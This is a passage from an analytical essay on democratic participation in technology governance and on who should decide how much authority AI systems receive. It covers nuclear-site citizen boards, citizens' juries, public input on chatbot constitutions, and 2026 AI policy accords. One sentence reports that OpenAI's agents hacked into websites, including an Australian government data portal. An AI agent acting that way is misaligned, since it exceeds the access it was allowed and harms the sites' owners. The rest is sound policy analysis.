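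In 2003 a federal judge's ruling halted plans to close such tanks. Lawless and Whitton credit the Savannah River board with prompting the department to sponsor a law that let the work resume. Hanford's board took no position, and the law left Hanford out. In *Citizen Contributions to the Closure of High-Level Waste (HLW) Tanks* (2013), Lawless also credits citizens with speeding up the department's first two tank closures, both at Savannah River. By 2022 he had concluded, in *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception*, that majority decisions were superior, and he recommended the same kind of open contest for human-machine systems.

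Lawless was not a neutral observer, since he helped found the Savannah River board and drafted a minority report in one of the disputes that he and Whitton describe. The comparison with Hanford is also weak. Hanford had 149 single-walled tanks and 28 double-walled ones, and Lawless and Whitton acknowledge that its tanks had leaked far more than Savannah River's. They also say that Hanford's "gridlock" was not a direct result of its board's consensus rule. In 2004 Washington State passed an initiative demanding that the department clean up existing waste before bringing in more, so people there may simply have wanted different things.

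Comparing all nine boards could have given better evidence. If the boards had drawn their decision rules at random, and the rule made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 126 chance that all five majority boards would outperform all four consensus boards. But the boards chose their own rules, and a community that already agreed about its site might have found majority voting more acceptable.

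Lawless and Whitton also ran a small laboratory study in which groups had 30 minutes to make decisions. Groups using majority rule made significantly more decisions, and an outside judge rated more of them as practical. Members endorsed the decisions about equally under both rules. This is reasonable evidence that voting is quicker, but not that it leads to the truth. Lawless and Whitton call majority rule "truth-seeking", yet the Savannah River board, perhaps rightly, put speed ahead of the National Academy of Sciences' advice to postpone closing some tanks until better technology was available.

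Other evaluations disagree about consensus. PNNL, one of the department's own laboratories, based *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* (2003) on interviews and visits at seven sites. Lawless and Whitton say it treated consensus as an improvement in democracy, and object that it relied on participants' opinions. A Harvard Belfer Center study of the boards questioned whether consensus is useful for highly contentious problems. In slides comparing Japan, Britain and the United States, Akiyoshi (2019) reported that majority rule made groups process more information and reduced feelings of dread, though less dread is an improvement only if people had overestimated the danger.

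Requiring consensus lets one member block a decision, a drawback that is undisputed in the evaluations. In 2005 Oregon blocked Hanford's board from signing a joint letter that gave some support to a national waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Majority rule can speed up decisions, but it can also expose a minority to the power of the majority. Under it, Oregon's two votes would have counted for little, even though Oregon had a seat precisely because it could suffer harm that others might ignore.

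### Whether the department listened

A board's procedure makes little difference if the agency ignores its advice. Sager and Zakaras interviewed 16 people involved with the Hanford board and classified the department's replies to five years of formal recommendations. The department agreed to change what it was doing in 4% of cases, mostly on public involvement rather than the clean-up itself. It left 30% of the board's points unanswered and disagreed with another 16%. In many of the remaining replies, the department was vague or said it was already doing what the board had asked.

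Exchange Monitor's *Savannah River Advisory Board Has Strong Track Record With DOE* reports that the department approved, at least in part, 15 of the board's 20 recommendations from 2016 and 2017. That seems much better than Hanford's record, but the figures are not comparable because Exchange Monitor counted partial approvals, whereas Sager and Zakaras looked for a clear commitment to change. A board can also get a high approval rate by recommending what the agency already plans to do.

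Hanford's board had more influence in other ways. In April 2009 it warned in a letter that beryllium, a light metal whose dust can scar the lungs, might be more widespread at the site than people realised. The board reported 27 confirmed cases of chronic disease and 88 workers who had become sensitive to the metal. Sager and Zakaras's interviewees mentioned this warning more often than any other case of influence, and said it had helped change the site's safety culture. The board could not order changes, so it also depended on pressure from outside groups.

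Savannah River's board has also opposed new uses of its site, voting 17 to 6 in 2013 against storing spent nuclear fuel there, according to *Savannah River Site Citizens Advisory Board says “no” to more nuclear waste* (2013), a statement by Friends of the Earth, which shared the board's position. But a board that relies on its sponsor for members can shrink without being abolished. Exchange Monitor's *Savannah River Citizens Board Seeks to Avoid Repeat of Membership Shortage* reports that two presidential administrations let this one fall to seven members.

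### A citizens' jury on automated decisions

Neither board dealt with AI. The Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity, held a citizens' jury on automated decision systems in 2018 and published the results in *Democratising decisions about technology* in 2019. A market research company recruited between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales. The quotas listed in RSA guidance to the project included equal numbers of men and women, at least 20% from ethnic minorities and at least 20% with disabilities. Over four days the jurors questioned 24 expert witnesses. They considered under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems.

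The jurors wanted people to make the decisions, with machines supplying predictions, and they asked for independent audits, a legal duty to explain decisions and a right of appeal. Their views depended heavily on who would run the system. They broadly supported its use in the National Health Service, which they trusted, and worried much more about facial recognition by the police. This supports Akiyoshi's point that trust in a machine depends on the institution around it.

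Experiments have shown that a person who is supposed to decide can easily end up approving whatever the machine predicts. The jurors partly anticipated this, and wanted staff to have training and the freedom to weigh other factors. One juror asked whether a desk sergeant who did the checks himself would reach the same decision as the machine, which is a good test of whether the sergeant adds anything.

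The RSA reported that the process seemed to calm some of the jurors' more alarmist fears and that experts felt they understood the public's reactions better. The jury could not require any police force, hospital or employer to follow its recommendations.

### Public rules for a chatbot

Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on rules proposed by the public. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, it asked about 1,000 American adults to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers chose participants who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on Polis, an online platform that finds statements that different groups support. Anthropic's staff removed duplicates and unsuitable statements and turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a set of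 principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training.

The public constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, but put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's principles, and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. This is evidence that public input need not make a model worse.

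The public-trained model was an experiment and not a product. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026 with a much longer one, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The participants helped decide how a machine should talk, but the company kept the decisions about how much authority it should have. Nobody in the exercise voted on how much of Anthropic's research Claude should lead, or on when the company should stop training a model.

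OpenAI has run similar exercises. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025 it reported asking more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, and comparing their judgements with the rules it had written for its models. It changed some rules where people disagreed with them. The 2025 exercise was more a survey than a deliberation, and OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

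An event in November 2025 addressed the question of authority more directly. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with companies including Meta and PayPal to bring together several hundred people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. It used a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks. They were more cautious about medical and financial tasks, but less so if users could approve each action beforehand. As with the RSA's jurors, their support depended on a safeguard that works only if people examine what they approve. The results did not bind the companies.

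### Competence, representation and steering

Hanford's board is some evidence against the objection that lay people do not know enough to take part in any of these exercises, because it produces detailed criticism of technical documents, including one of 6,000 pages. However, its members serve for years, and several are scientists or former workers at the site. Sager and Zakaras think this mixture matters because the specialists can challenge the department's experts, and the other members make them explain themselves in language the public can follow.

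A randomly chosen group with four days to learn cannot do the same job, but it can decide how to weigh wrongful suspensions against missed frauds if someone else estimates both honestly. Experts still make a value choice when they decide which harms to estimate. Jurors can reduce that problem by asking for figures that the experts left out.

Small panels also can't represent everybody. If a minority makes up 3% of the population, a random jury of 29 has a 41% chance of including none of its members (0.97²⁹). Quotas solve this only for the characteristics that organisers think of. The RSA acknowledged that its jurors were not statistically representative, and it held two separate workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, whose experiences might have been drowned out in the main group. Separate workshops like these are probably more useful than a larger jury for people whom a system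 affects in unusual ways.

The risk that sponsors will steer the process is more serious, because they choose the question and often the witnesses. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, funded the RSA's jury. The RSA says it kept editorial control and that an independent advisory group assessed its materials, but RSA staff summarised the discussions and wrote the report. Jurors could correct the summaries.

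The jury may also have begun more favourable to automated decision systems than the public. The organisers tried to recruit roughly equal numbers of people with positive, neutral and negative attitudes to technology, but in a YouGov survey of 2,074 adults for the same project, 60% opposed these systems in recruitment and criminal justice. The jury's task was to find acceptable conditions for their use. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether its conditional support reflects what people think once they are well informed or the way the organisers set up the exercise.

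### The Danish consensus conferences

Denmark has the longest experience with this kind of participation. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held consensus conferences on subjects such as gene technology and food irradiation. The board wrote to a random sample of citizens and chose about 14 of those who volunteered. They spent two weekends preparing, decided what to ask, and then questioned experts in public for several days before writing a report. Because the panel chose its own questions, it was harder to steer than the RSA's jury, although the board still picked the subject. The panels were not representative of the country, since their members had to volunteer and have two weekends free.

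The first conference is the usual example of success. Its panel opposed using public money for gene technology in animals, and parliament excluded such work from its first national biotechnology programme. Parliament might have reached the same decision without the panel, since many politicians already had doubts about gene technology. Simon Joss, who studied the conferences' effects in the 1990s, found that the conferences seldom led directly to legislation, although many members of parliament knew about them.

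Maja Horst and Alan Irwin argued in 2010 that the conferences should not be judged only by their direct effects on policy, because they also expressed a Danish ideal of reaching agreement through public discussion. That may explain why the method worked less well in countries without that tradition. But a country can value the discussion and still disregard its recommendations, so their argument does little to rebut the criticism that politicians ignore the advice. Despite this tradition, the Danish government ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board continued as a private foundation.

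### How to test participation fairly

Sager and Zakaras say that a board has influence when the agency acts more as the board wanted than it would have without the board. This is a better standard than an approval rate, because it gives a panel no credit for recommending what its sponsor was about to do anyway. It also requires evidence of what would have happened without the board.

Hospitals about to buy triage software could supply that evidence. Each would first file a plan stating which decisions the software may make, who can overrule it and how the hospital would manage without it. Researchers would then randomly assign half the plans to citizens' panels and half to expert reviews of equal cost. If 10% of hospitals changed the software's authority after an expert review and 40% did so after a panel, the trial would need about 32 hospitals in each group to detect the difference reliably.

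A changed plan may not be a better one, so researchers would have to return two years later to count the mistakes that harmed patients, compare them across groups, and check how often patients who appealed got a decision reversed in time. They should also record which problems the panels and the experts had predicted, including those that never occurred. This would test, without relying on hindsight, whether outsiders see problems that designers miss.

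To test whether the choice of witnesses steers a panel, researchers could have two panels consider the same plan, with the software's supplier choosing the witnesses for one and a patients' group choosing them for the other. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, the choice of witnesses would matter more than the deliberation. The hospitals should also have to answer each recommendation in writing, and raters who did not know which kind of review had produced the recommendation could judge whether the answer addressed it. At Hanford, 30% of the board's points went unanswered even though the department had committed to written replies.

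## Rival answers to who should decide

A citizens' panel at a hospital might want triage software only to recommend which patient a doctor sees next, while the emergency doctors might want it to decide at night, when few of them are on duty. Calling for "scholars and citizens" to take part does not settle which group prevails, and none of the boards and juries described so far had final authority. Elected governments, technical experts, developers, military commanders, buyers and international bodies all have a serious claim to it.

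### Governments and their experts

Elected governments have the best claim to make rules for people who disagree. Voters can remove them, courts can review what they do, and their rules bind companies that would rather not comply.

But legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, and the Act came into force only in August 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise but slow tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can keep up better if it sets aims in law and lets a regulator update the details, but unelected officials then make many of the decisions.

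Elected politicians also disagree with each other. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Both won elections, though probably not because of their views on AI. Saying that "the government" should make the final decision therefore doesn't settle which branch should make it, or whether a national law may override a state's.

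Technical experts can measure a machine's errors, for example in detecting benefit fraud, but they cannot settle which errors are acceptable. Some governments already set a goal and let experts choose how to meet it. The British government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. If inflation reaches 6%, everyone can see that the committee has missed the target. "People stay in control of machines" is much harder to measure, so experts given that target would largely decide for themselves what it meant.

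### Developers and commanders

Developers know their systems best, and only they can stop a training run within minutes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a responsible developer can also improve its rivals, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is his own observation, and this method can only spread practices that recruits care about. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's "top" is inadequate and that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set the example. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

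Developers also have a lot to gain or lose from the rules. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed a draft for a possible share offering when Amodei called for a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Both points are reasons not to let the companies write the rules alone, though neither makes their warnings false. In August, after US officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, the government kept its framework for the most capable models private. Smaller developers were unhappy about that, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

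Military commanders answer for the lives of their troops and the lawfulness of their attacks, and they have a good reason to keep the rules for their drones secret. If an air force announced that its drones fly home whenever they lose radio contact, an enemy would jam their radios. But the same secrecy could hide from the public that a commander has let drones choose their own targets. A legislature's defence committee can examine such rules in closed session, which lets some elected representatives check them without revealing them to an enemy.

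Commanders may also hand decisions to machines without meaning to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if there are no clear rules on which decisions people must make.

Developers' and commanders' claims to decide conflicted in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter accusing officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A company is entitled to decline a sale, but its refusal protects the public only until a rival accepts. If every supplier refused, a few executives would have overruled an elected government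 on a matter of defence. A law against the disputed uses would be more durable and more legitimate than a company's refusal.

### Markets and international bodies

The main advantage of leaving the decision to buyers is flexibility. A hospital that dislikes its triage software can change supplier without waiting for parliament, and two hospitals can make different choices. But the hospital chooses on behalf of its patients, who suffer when the software makes mistakes.

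A bank might save €1 million a year by dropping human review of its lending model, while applicants whom the model wrongly rejects lose €3 million. The bank would gain, but the bank and applicants together would be €2 million worse off. Requiring the bank to compensate those applicants would change its choice only if they could find out that the model had wrongly rejected them. The low ratings for designs that curb overreliance suggest that people don't reliably protect their control when they choose software for their own use, either.

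An international body could set terms for developers everywhere, but it would depend on its member states to enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Its inspectors can look for physical evidence, and AI inspectors could likewise find the large data centres needed to train an advanced model, but anyone who steals the finished model can copy it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

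### Who counts as affected

Democracy gives final authority to "the people", but someone first has to decide which people. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this boundary problem in 1983. A group can't settle its own membership by voting, because it would already need to know who may vote.

One common answer gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on which options are on the agenda and which one wins, so including everyone who might be affected would give nearly everybody in the world a say on nearly everything. That seems absurd for a town's parking rules but much less so for advanced AI. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, but AI developed there can affect people elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites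 including an Australian government data portal. Australians had no vote on the American rules under which OpenAI operated those agents.

A narrower answer gives a say only to those who are subject to a power. An investor loses money if a court bans a lending model, but the model can keep an applicant from getting a home, so the applicant has the stronger claim to a say. If being subject to a power means being legally bound by it, this answer leaves out the Australians, because American law does not bind them. It includes them if the phrase means being exposed to a power they cannot check, as in Pettit's theory of domination. That reading fits AI better, since an agent can break into a computer without any authority over its owner.

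Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have influence over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Emergency patients would have more say than other taxpayers in a dispute over triage software. The proposal makes sense of the seats Oregon received on Hanford's board, but it gives considerable power to whoever measures the stakes.

Future people have a stake in the decision but cannot vote or choose a representative. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but cannot overrule them. The commissioner has to guess what unborn people will want, and those people cannot remove a commissioner who guesses badly.

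Keeping decisions reversible, as Collingridge advised, is a more dependable way to give future people a say. This does not help when delay also does permanent harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slowing AI might lead to similar deaths, which no later decision could reverse.

### Going first

The usual objection to national rules is that rivals in other countries will carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, A and B, with A's payoff first.

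| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races either way, and so does B, for the same reason. Each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both slowed down.

A penalty can change this. Racing gains a developer one point in either case, so slowing down becomes the better choice once the expected penalty exceeds one point. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed two points, and if they catch one in ten, ten points. Better inspection therefore makes an agreement possible with smaller penalties, which governments might be willing to impose.

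The dilemma may also be less severe than the table implies. Racing alone might be worth only 2 points if an accident could ruin the developer that raced. Each developer would then prefer to slow down if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. Inspection would help even without penalties, because each could see that the other had slowed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest", which fits this version of the dilemma. If he is right, reassuring developers that others will slow down matters more than punishing those that race.

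A larger lead over China in AI would make it safer for the United States to slow development, but the measures that protect that lead give China a reason not to cooperate. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

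The competition objection is strongest against limits on developing capabilities that a rival could use for attack, and weak against rules on how machines make decisions at home. If France required that doctors be able to overrule triage software, Chinese hospitals would gain nothing that threatened French patients. Countries can sometimes act alone even in a global industry. In March 2019 China's aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 Max two days before the United States did, and it later decided for itself when the planes could carry passengers again.

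A large market can also extend its rules abroad, because foreign companies must follow them to sell there. This works for a chatbot that a company wants to sell in Europe, but less well for a model that a Californian laboratory uses only for its own research, because that model may never reach the European market.

### Who decided in 2026

The most prominent decisions of 2026 came from very different people, and few had legal force.

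| Decision | Date | Legal force | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect from 1 January | Binding on large developers | Elected state legislature passed it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July | None | None, since company employees signed it |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose AI | From 2 August | Binding, with fines | Elected legislators approved the Act |
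| Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 12 September | None | None |
| White House accord | 29 September | None | Elected president signed, without a vote in Congress |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Agreed in September | None | Governments only |

The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not commit their companies to slowing down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports the number of signatories on the first day and names Amodei among them. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, published the next day, puts the count at 1,224 and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter was therefore a statement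 by the companies as well as an appeal from their employees.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. In his November essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. As thezvi explains, Amodei presented these as a minimum and opposed broad federal preemption, which would stop states from adding their own rules.

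Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but those supervisors work for public authorities that can order a bank to change. Even that power may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An evaluator with full access but no power to order changes would depend even more on the company's goodwill.

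Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, while Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In the one-page document, the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", but unlike a constitution, it gives no one outside the companies a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as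 an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

On 3 December, officials and the six companies set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. They may also give the promises some indirect legal force. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised an external audit and never held one would be taking a legal risk. According to Baker Botts, the FTC is already investigating several AI companies.

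The public may still influence a later law, though the accord's terms are already settled. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It is to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due by early February 2027.

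The EU's powers are much stronger. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order their withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company of that size could treat as a minor expense. An early version of another Californian bill, SB 813, would instead have had the state license private bodies to certify developers.

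The US–China dialogue has the widest reach of these initiatives and the vaguest content. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to meet for a dialogue by November. The Straits Times quotes the fund manager Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping said they should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The meeting came days after new American export restrictions, and the presidents announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

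The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to always keep people involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement. An officer who approves every target without reviewing it is still "involved", so a country could keep the promise while its officers had only nominal control.

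Neither binding law in the table limits how fast a company may develop AI. The proposals to limit the pace came from people who run or work for the companies, and depend on governments that have so far declined to act on them.

### Dividing the decision

Authority over a decision can be divided among several parties. Someone has to set limits on what a machine may decide, someone has to test whether it stays within them, and someone has to be able to stop it. Existing proposals assign these tasks differently.

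Under the White House accord, companies set their own limits and choose the auditor. This is quick, and the people who know the most do most of the work, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Auditors of company accounts have the same incentive. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A similar board for AI auditors would leave testing in private hands while making lenient auditors easier to catch.

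The early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their AI caused. Private certifiers could recruit specialists faster than a state agency. But developers could seek out the most lenient certifier, and an injured person might then lose in court as a result. A state could reduce this risk by assigning certifiers at random or withdrawing the licences of those whose clients caused unusual harm.

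In a third arrangement, citizens help set limits, experts test compliance, and the legislature is responsible for both. For triage software, a citizens' panel might recommend that the software never send a patient home and that it miss no more than one heart attack in 500. The legislature would adopt these limits or publish its reasons for changing them. Public inspectors would test the software against the adopted limits and suspend it if it failed. The legislature would have to answer to voters if patients died because a limit was too loose or because the inspectors it had appointed and funded had not tested the software properly.

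This is slower than the accord, but it gives the panel's work a route to a binding decision. Such a route worked in Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. A referendum on every triage system would be impractical, so the legislature would have to make most decisions itself.

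The rule for stopping a machine should differ from the rule for starting it, because the first person to notice a danger may not be the one with the strongest claim to decide. The developer, the hospital and the inspectors should each be able to halt the software alone, but restarting it after a serious failure should require the inspectors' consent. Giving more bodies this power also leads to more needless stops. If five bodies each wrongly halted a system in 1% of years, independently of one another, patients would lose it in nearly 5% of years. That is tolerable only if the hospital can work without the software for a few days.

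Overseeing military systems would require closed hearings and inspectors with security clearance. Limits on the pace of frontier AI development would have to involve at least the American and Chinese governments, since no national legislature can decide for both countries. Rules for hospitals, benefit offices and banks can start without secret oversight or international cooperation.

The third arrangement also depends on legislators who can tell whether an inspector's report is any good. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to explain technical questions to its members from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. A legislature without such staff may approve test results much as the bus cooperative approves its timetables, and it would then have the final say in name only.
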